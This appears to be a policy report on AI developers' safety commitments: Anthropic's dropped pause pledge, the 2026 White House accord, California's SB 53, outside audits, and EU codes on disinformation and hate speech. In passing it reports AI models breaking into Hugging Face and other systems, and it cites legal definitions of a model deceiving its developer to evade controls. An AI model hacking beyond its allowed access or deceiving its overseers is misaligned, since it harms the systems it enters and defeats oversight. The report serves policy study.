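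The companies may have had good reasons for these revisions, and a company can make its public text vaguer while making its internal rules stricter. But the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their reasons for changing their approach, and without those reasons outsiders cannot tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels by their dangerous capabilities and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

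Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests had proved too imprecise to settle whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to RAND research that Anthropic cited, protecting a model's parameters from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

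Competition was the underlying problem. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two developers in the earlier example faced the same dilemma, but here there was the added worry that pausing would leave the lead to less careful companies.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

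The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in the first group but moves protection against theft by foreign states to the second. It will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, which resembles the conditional promise that Han and colleagues modelled. But no rival has accepted Anthropic's conditions, and nobody would punish a rival that ignored them.

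In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it called nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. This makes the company more open, and METR's critical review in October 2026 shows that outsiders can use the reports to challenge it. But the policy requires an independent review only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

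The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore already doubted that the company would ever pause, but they report that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding.

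According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, interpreted the policy change differently. He told TIME it meant that Anthropic thought "it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models (Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

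Williams and Freund at first rather disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They argue that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. That is a good argument for changing the text, but the new text does not serve the promise's original purpose. A pause would have been a costly signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and governments might have acted on it. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on is much easier to ignore. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work.

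The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the need to meet its own standard pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It began using these filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and the idea later became part of the EU code and California's frontier AI law. Anthropic has an obvious interest in giving this account, but the filters exist and the dates are consistent with it.

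Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which it had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It did publish its reasons, as the text also required. The British and South Korean governments, which had announced the commitments, had no formal power to reject those reasons.

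## The 2026 White House accord and California's frontier AI law

On 29 September 2026, seven months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic joined five other companies and President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new pledge to the US government. The accord calls for outside auditors to check each company's safety controls. By contrast, under a law California adopted exactly a year earlier, developers write their own safety frameworks and the state can penalise them for not following them.

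Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers companies' most advanced models, whether or not those models are more intelligent than people.

### A text written in about a week

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He had been talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All these sources are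 anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations gave much the same account.

The EU code took more than nine months to draft and had nearly 1,000 people in its plenary. The only people these reports describe as shaping the accord were executives and officials.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed. Both had signed the EU code, which Meta had refused to sign on the grounds that it went too far. Meta's decision to sign the accord is easier to understand when it is compared with the EU code, because the accord's terms fit on one page and no regulator has the power to interpret them.

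### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
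- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The first layer applies during training as well as after release. This is a strength, because many duties in the EU code start only at release, and it is doubtful whether the code covers models that never reach the market. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, clearly a response to the summer's break-ins.

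The accord does not specify any tests, or how much risk is too much. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so most of the content had yet to be decided when they signed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was among the experts who criticised the accord, and called for legal liability and regulation instead. The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). For instance, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had already agreed to testing by independent experts.

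### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates. Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and it adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, it agreed the following dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

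| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping the accord |

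Outsiders can check some of these promises fairly easily. For example, they can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, and the company can name the firm. Most of the 2023 promises were harder to check.

The dates are much less informative about quality. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The standards are "internal", so each company apparently sets its own minimum.

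The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. A good auditor could use that month to criticise a draft, but a company could also choose an auditor it expects to accept whatever standards it writes. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, when it can confirm that they exist but can hardly confirm that anyone follows them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold this meeting.

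### What happens to a company that does not comply

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company has no auditor by January, the task force can criticise it in public. The Federal Trade Commission could also act if the company had misled consumers, as with the earlier pledges.

The signatories did accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and the prospect of such laws could have encouraged companies to keep to the accord. But on the day he signed, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails, so a company would have had little reason to think that breaking the accord would lead to a law.

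The people involved disagreed about whether more would follow. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as complete, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The fourth layer may have some effect on its own. If an auditor warns directors about a problem in writing, they cannot easily claim later that they knew nothing about it, which gives them a personal reason to ask questions.

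### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would not cover Heron, the invented model trained with about 10^25. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

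A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

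The law has several other requirements:

- Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases it. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
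- Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and less than 0.002% for one with revenue of $60 billion, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. If a developer expects to earn $1 billion a year from a new model, each week of delay postpones about $19 million. Skipping a promised test to save a week could therefore be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught, unless the state could prove many separate violations. The publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

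The law also faces political opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat to SB 53 comes from the courts and from Congress, which could override it with a federal law.

### An alleged breach

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "high" level for cybersecurity under its own framework. According to the group, the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting contrary to the company's intentions, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

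OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The allegation came from a campaigning group and was not a finding by a court or the attorney general.

Under a pledge with no legal force, this would have been an argument about what OpenAI had meant. SB 53's main contribution was to make it a legal question by turning a sentence the company wrote for itself into a duty. The law could also weaken future commitments, since a lawyer who reads about the dispute may advise a client to write "may consider" instead of "will". SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet.

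The duty to explain any changes limits this somewhat. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. A large developer that weakened its framework now would have to publish a justification, and critics could compare the old text with the new one.

### Incidents the law may miss

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from one of the catastrophic risks the law defines. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

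When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to California only if the models had deceived it in that way. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California would learn more from the quarterly summaries on internal use, which cover unreleased models like the one OpenAI mainly blamed. But the developer writes those summaries, and the state has no staff inside the company to check them.

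An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this before they passed it. The accord has the opposite weakness, as a comparison shows:

| | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Every developer above the thresholds |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The company | The company |
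| Outside check | An auditor that the company hires | None required |
| What the company must make public | A roadmap for its safety controls | Its framework and a report on each new model |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What an outside audit can establish

How much the accord adds therefore depends on the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a good audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, but they also know best what developers let outsiders see.

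The paper distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend mostly on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on one system. The first level is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all advanced AI. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible when the paper came out.

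A low-level audit can show that a company's evidence supports its claims, but not that the evidence is complete. If Norda hid a worrying test result, its auditor might never find out. The accord does not specify an audit level, so a company could comply with the lowest-level audit.

#### Access

Suppose Norda claims that the computers it uses to test models are not connected to the internet. An auditor that sees only documents can confirm that Norda has a policy of keeping them offline, but one with access to the network settings can check whether the claim is true. The same claim would have been false at Anthropic in 2026, because a configuration error had connected test models to real systems.

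The number of settings the auditor checks also matters. If Norda has 1,000 test environments and 4 are wrongly connected, an auditor that inspects 50 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. It would have to inspect almost 440 for a 90% chance. A program that checked all 1,000 automatically would be cheaper and better, but Norda would have to let the auditor run it on its systems.

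Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date, since an engineer could connect a new environment the next morning. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring, and would carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident. The accord sets a single deadline for hiring an auditor, which falls far short of this proposal.

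#### Independence and payment

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse for AI than for accounting. An accounting firm that offends one company can find hundreds of other clients, but an auditor that works only for the accord's signatories has at most six. If all six paid the same, losing one would cost the auditor a sixth of its income.

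The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The terms announced in December include none of these safeguards. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but the company decides who qualifies as independent.

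#### Publication

Audit reports contain details that could help a thief or a competitor, so the paper allows the public version to be redacted, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators see the whole report. Under the accord, the report goes to the board committee, but no announced term requires the company to send it to the task force or publish any of it. An auditor could therefore find serious faults without anyone else outside the company hearing of them.

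### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories had already gone further in one respect by letting outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
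| How much | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

METR's staff have broader access at Anthropic than OpenAI's assessors have at OpenAI. They can follow a problem from a test result to the meeting where managers discussed it, which is close to what the paper expects at the second level of assurance. An assessor with an agreed scope may have to stop where the scope ends. If one of OpenAI's assessors studies a model's internal workings and another studies its behaviour in tests, both may miss that the company's security team has ignored a warning.

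OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four organisations with different methods. If one misses something or becomes too friendly with the company, another may not. Anthropic also has evaluators other than METR, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The rights over publication also differ. Almost everything an evaluator sees inside a developer is confidential, so a right to redact confidential information could let a developer remove much of what makes a report worth reading. Anthropic's promise of "narrow" redactions is safer if the company keeps to it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report that same month showed how much the removed details can matter. A right to request a delay is less worrying because an assessor can refuse, but even a short delay can matter if people are already using the model.

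Anthropic likened METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot stop a release. They can still see what the company left out of a model report, which a regulator reading the report cannot.

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably present these arrangements as meeting the accord's third layer, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator". If so, the December deadline will change little at either company. It could have more effect at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

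### Making the accord's promises enforceable

A large developer could already make its promise of an outside check under the accord legally binding in California by writing it into its framework. If the framework said that an outside auditor would inspect the developer's test environments every quarter and that the developer would publish the findings within 30 days, SB 53 would oblige the developer to keep that promise. If it did not, the attorney general could sue for a penalty.

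A company has little to gain from volunteering for this, and it would take on a legal risk its rivals had avoided. California could remove that disadvantage by restoring the audit requirement it cut from the bill, since the requirement would apply to every large developer, including Microsoft and Amazon if they train models above the threshold.

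## Earlier EU codes on disinformation, hate speech and data protection

In 2025, the EU brought two older codes for online platforms, on disinformation and on hate speech, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online services. Both began as promises not backed by any statute, and auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep them. Codes under the EU's data protection law were based on a statute from the start. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls these data protection codes perhaps the closest precedent for the EU's AI code.

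### Disinformation: from loose promises to indicators

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in autumn 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised, among other things, to label political adverts, close fake accounts and help researchers study false stories. Much disinformation is legal, so the Commission could not simply order platforms to remove it.

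The first disinformation code had no agreed way to measure success. A platform could report that it had closed a million fake accounts worldwide without estimating how many remained or how many had targeted Europeans. In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission found that platforms applied the code unevenly, important terms had no common definition, and researchers still lacked data.

The Commission then asked for a stronger text. The June 2022 version had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. For many of these measures, large platforms had to report indicators for each EU country, such as the number of false posts they had labelled. But each signatory still chose which measures to accept, and nobody could penalise it for a poor report.

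Twitter signed the 2022 version of the disinformation code four months before Elon Musk bought the company. In February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's first report for lacking data, and in May Twitter left the code. Leaving carried no direct penalty, but the DSA's duties for the largest platforms took effect that August whether or not a company had signed. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the DSA. Two of the three infringements, a deficient archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers' access to data, concerned subjects that the code also covers, so the legal backstop worked, but the fine came two and a half years after X had left the code.

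### What the platforms delivered

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, rated how well Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok kept their commitments on their services in the first half of 2024. According to PulseZ's *From Promises to PR*, only Google earned a "high" rating for supporting fact-checkers, while the other three got "partial" or "low". Platforms often labelled misleading posts but rarely said whether the labels worked.

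In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) studied the same four companies and concluded that they had largely not kept their promises of transparency to fact-checkers. Ratings like these can show that a company left out a figure or worked with too few fact-checkers, but not whether fewer people believed false stories, which was the reason for having a code.

### The cuts of January 2025

On 22 January 2025, a few months before the code was due to come under the DSA, the Commission published updated lists of the commitments each platform was willing to make. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted them for each service. The table combines some of its figures.

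| Services | Commitments in 2022 | In 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 103 | −54% |
| Google Advertising | 79 | 42 | −47% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 225 | 192 | −15% |
| Messenger and WhatsApp | 67 | 61 | −9% |

Overall, the platforms cut their commitments by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *DRI Statement on Platforms Reducing Commitments Ahead of Strengthened Code of Conduct*. These counts weight all commitments equally, so they exaggerate the loss if a company dropped a promise about a feature it did not offer.

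Some of the dropped commitments mattered, however. Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn withdrew from the whole chapter on fact-checking, and EFCSN (2025), a European network of fact-checkers, complained the same day. Google was the company with the best rating for fact-checking. In June it also announced that it would stop showing fact-check snippets in its search results, according to EFCSN (2025). Meta kept its fact-checking commitments in Europe, even though Mark Zuckerberg had just announced that the company would move away from fact-checkers. It hinted that this might change.

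The timing has two plausible explanations. Donald Trump had returned to office two days earlier, and his allies regarded fact-checking as censorship. The companies also knew that auditors would soon examine whatever they had promised. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned in general terms that companies lose their incentive to promise more than the law requires if regulators enforce the extra promises like legal duties. The cuts are consistent with that warning, but the political change makes it impossible to tell how far the audits caused them.

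EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) is more critical. It examined the companies' reports for the second half of 2024 and found that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. If so, the shorter lists of commitments were a more accurate record of what those platforms did. But the companies could still call themselves signatories, and a user who saw their names on the list would not know that they had dropped many of their commitments.

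### Auditing the promises that remain

The disinformation code has been part of the DSA framework since 1 July 2025. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report on it every six months, and independent auditors check each year whether they keep their commitments. The European Commission treats the code as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35 of the DSA, which requires these companies to reduce the systemic risks of their services.

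A platform may still refuse to sign, or may accept only some commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* argues that the platform must then show that its own measures work at least as well. The DSA's preamble is a little softer, stating that refusing an invitation to take part without a proper explanation can count against a company when the Commission decides whether it has broken the law.

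The platform pays for its audit, as the signatories of the White House accord will pay for theirs, but the DSA limits the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must publish the audit report and explain how it will respond to any criticism in it.

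The audit results so far provide little information about the disinformation code, because they cover the DSA's duties in general and the code joined the audits only at the very end of the 2024/2025 period. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, counted the opinions in the DSA audits for that period and found that 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. KPMG also notes that the Commission's investigations limit what auditors can conclude overall.

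Even a thorough audit of the code checks a company only against the commitments it accepted, so a company can raise its score by dropping commitments it doesn't keep. LinkedIn had 99 commitments in 2022 and 48 in 2025. If it had been fulfilling only those 48 all along, its score would have risen from 48% to 100% without any change in what it did.

### How test notices worked under the hate-speech code

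The Commission agreed a separate code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. The companies' main promise was to review most notices of hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content if it was illegal. This was easier to test than anything in the disinformation code.

The Commission began testing them within months. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes the procedure:

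1. For about six weeks, organisations in many EU countries collected posts that they considered illegal under national law.
2. They reported each post through the platform's normal tools, posing as ordinary users.
3. If the platform ignored a notice, they could report the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations that the platform recognises as expert.
4. They recorded what the platform did and how long it took, and sent the data to the Commission, which published the results.

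The removal rate is the share of reported posts that the platforms took down. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices, and the platforms removed 63.6% of the posts.

### The results, round by round

The figures below come from European Commission reports, mainly *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018), *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) and *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

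| Results published | Posts removed | Notices reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| May 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 82% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% | 64% |

Removal rates varied widely between companies, which the average does not show. Facebook's rose from 28% in the first round to almost 88% in the fifth and then fell to 69%, while Twitter's never reached 50%. Microsoft received no notices in some rounds, so the test could not show whether it was keeping its promise.

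The slight recovery in 2022 came entirely from YouTube, whose removal rate rose from 58.8% to 90.4%. Every other platform with a published rate removed a smaller share than the year before. If YouTube's rate had stayed at its 2021 level, it would have removed about 134 fewer posts, and the average would have fallen to just under 60%.

Musk's takeover of Twitter cannot explain the decline, because the 2022 test ended in May and he bought the company that October. One group of organisations that ran its own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought the pandemic had distracted platforms from hate speech. That may explain part of the decline, but review times got much worse in 2022, when the pandemic was easing.

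### How much of the improvement came from the code

The Commission presented the rise from 28% to 72% in just over two years as a great success, but the code may not account for all of it, because other pressures on platforms were growing at the same time. In 2017, Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal content. Platforms that hired reviewers because of that law would also have done better in the Commission's tests.

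The best evidence for the code's own effect comes from smaller platforms. According to the Commission's 2019 assessment, the video site Dailymotion and the gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com rewrote their rules on hate speech with a view to joining the code. Before the code, users who reported hate speech rarely got an answer from any platform, but by 2019 platforms answered about two-thirds of test notices.

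The assessment also includes a rare attempt to measure the amount of hate speech. A study for the Commission followed about 175 prolific "haters", who wrote 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 but only 7,400 by the time of the study in 2018. This is weak evidence, because people chosen for being unusually active in one year tend to be less active later, and some may have moved to other sites.

In 2019 and 2022, Michalon surveyed the organisations that ran the tests and received 27 and 23 usable responses. Most reported that the code had significantly improved their relations with platforms, a less expected benefit of the tests. One organisation had struggled before the code to get Instagram to restore its trusted-flagger status, and the new relationship made this possible. The organisations were nevertheless sceptical of the test results. In both years, they gave the reports an average score of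 about 2.7 out of 5 for how accurately these represented platforms' normal behaviour.

### Tests that the companies could see coming

The organisations were sceptical because the Commission told companies roughly when each test would take place. It did not give them exact dates, but a sudden rise in reports from certain countries would have revealed them. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew about the tests but denied that this affected the results.

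Several groups therefore ran unannounced tests of their own, often with EU money. In one project, the same organisations collected data during the official tests of 2018 and 2019 and outside them in 2019 and 2020. With few exceptions, platforms removed more posts within 24 hours during the official tests.

Another project found that platforms assessed 98% of the reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania. The samples ranged from 48 to 122 posts per country.

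In June 2022, a few weeks after the official test, organisations in five countries repeated it. INACH is the network that coordinates many of the organisations. Its *ME shadow report 2022* (2022) shows that platforms were quicker than in the official test in some of these countries and slower in others.

The Commission called off the official tests in 2023 and 2024 while it negotiated a new version of the code with the companies. One participant told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on the companies. INACH ran a replacement test in autumn 2023 with 20 organisations and more than 2,000 posts, and reported the results in its *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023).

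| Platform | Official test, 2022 | Unofficial test, 2023: ordinary users' notices | Unofficial test, 2023: trusted flaggers' notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 69% | 29% | 78% |
| Instagram | 58% | 26% | 70% |
| TikTok | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| Twitter (X) | 45% | 19% | 21% |
| YouTube | 90% | 12% | 29% |

About three-quarters of the notices in the 2022 test came through ordinary channels, so the ordinary users' column is the closer comparison. By that measure every platform did worse, and YouTube went from first to last. The difference is too large to blame entirely on the lack of warning. X had cut many of its staff by then, and the organisations could not always tell whether YouTube had removed a post. Still, Facebook removed 78% of what experts reported and 29% of what ordinary users reported, so most of its users got a much poorer service than the experts' results suggest.

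### What a removal rate leaves out

The people who reported the posts also decided that they were illegal. No court checked their decisions, and the companies disputed some of them. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the notices it received and Instagram with 16.4%. If Facebook was right in all of those disagreements, it could not have removed much more than 84% of the reported posts without deleting some it should have kept.

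The removal rate cannot show whether platforms delete too many legitimate posts, because the sample contains none. Every post in it is one that somebody wanted taken down, so a platform that deleted everything users reported would score 100%. The Commission's 2019 evaluation found no sign of excessive removal, according to eucrim's *Commission*, a report in a European criminal law journal. The Commission's figures do show that reviewers distinguished between posts. In 2022, for instance, platforms removed 69.6% of calls for murder or violence and 59.1% of posts that used defamatory words or pictures.

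Appeals provide some evidence of how often platforms remove posts by mistake. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook removed 4 million posts for hate speech, received 1.1 million appeals against such removals and restored 130,000 posts, equal to about 12% of appeals and 3% of removals. The true error rate could be higher, because many people never appeal and Facebook was judging its own decisions.

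Under the DSA, users can now also take disputes over these decisions to an independent body such as the Appeals Centre Europe. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that by May 2026 the centre had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, which included both deleting too much and deleting too little. These cases come only from users who chose to complain, so they do not give an error rate either, but they do include wrongful deletions, which the removal rate does not measure.

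A deeper objection to the 2016 code was that it let companies remove lawful speech under a government-backed scheme, because it told them to check posts against their own rules first and against national law only "where necessary". Bukovská (2019), in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, an analysis from the free-expression group Article 19, criticised both the code's legal basis and the system it created. A code for AI developers could raise the same concern if it led them to block lawful requests, although most of the EU's AI code concerns how companies test and protect their models.

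### The revised hate-speech code

The Commission endorsed a new version of the code on 20 January 2025 and brought it under the DSA. The organisations that had run the tests for years did not help write it, even though Article 45 of the DSA envisages a role for civil society in drawing up such codes. According to Michalon, the Commission told them that they had not helped write the first code either.

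According to Covington's *Introduction of the Revised Code of Conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025), signatories now promise to review at least half of the notices from approved "monitoring reporters" within 24 hours and to make their best efforts to reach two-thirds. The firm promise to review half is hardly stricter than the 2016 promise to review a majority. The checking has changed, however, because seven of the 12 signatories are large enough to need an annual audit that covers the code.

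The first test under the new code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concludes that the platforms kept their promise to review most notices within 24 hours. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that platforms reviewed 57.7% of 3,356 notices within that time and removed 60.6% of the content. The 24-hour reviews met the minimum but were about 300 short of two-thirds of all notices.

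The Commission warns against comparing these results with earlier rounds because the method changed significantly. Platforms can now dispute cases or classify them as errors, and every platform tested except X did so for a significant share of cases. Many of the errors apparently arose because reporters had used the wrong channel. Only 241 of the 362 notices sent to TikTok counted as valid.

Excluding a third of the notices can change the result. For TikTok, the Commission's removal rates were 67.7% for ordinary channels and 83.8% for designated ones. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives 61.6% and 66.7%, though part of the difference may come from its smaller sample, which covers only about half of the participating organisations. Removing invalid notices is reasonable, since a platform should not be penalised for someone else's mistake. But an ordinary user can also choose the wrong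 button, and the organisations described most platforms' reporting tools as complex and opaque.

INACH's averages also conceal poor results for some platforms and languages. By INACH's count, YouTube reviewed only 20% of notices within 24 hours and showed no sign of having reviewed 74%. In Malta, platforms removed none of the reported posts or videos in Maltese, even when the reporters supplied translations.

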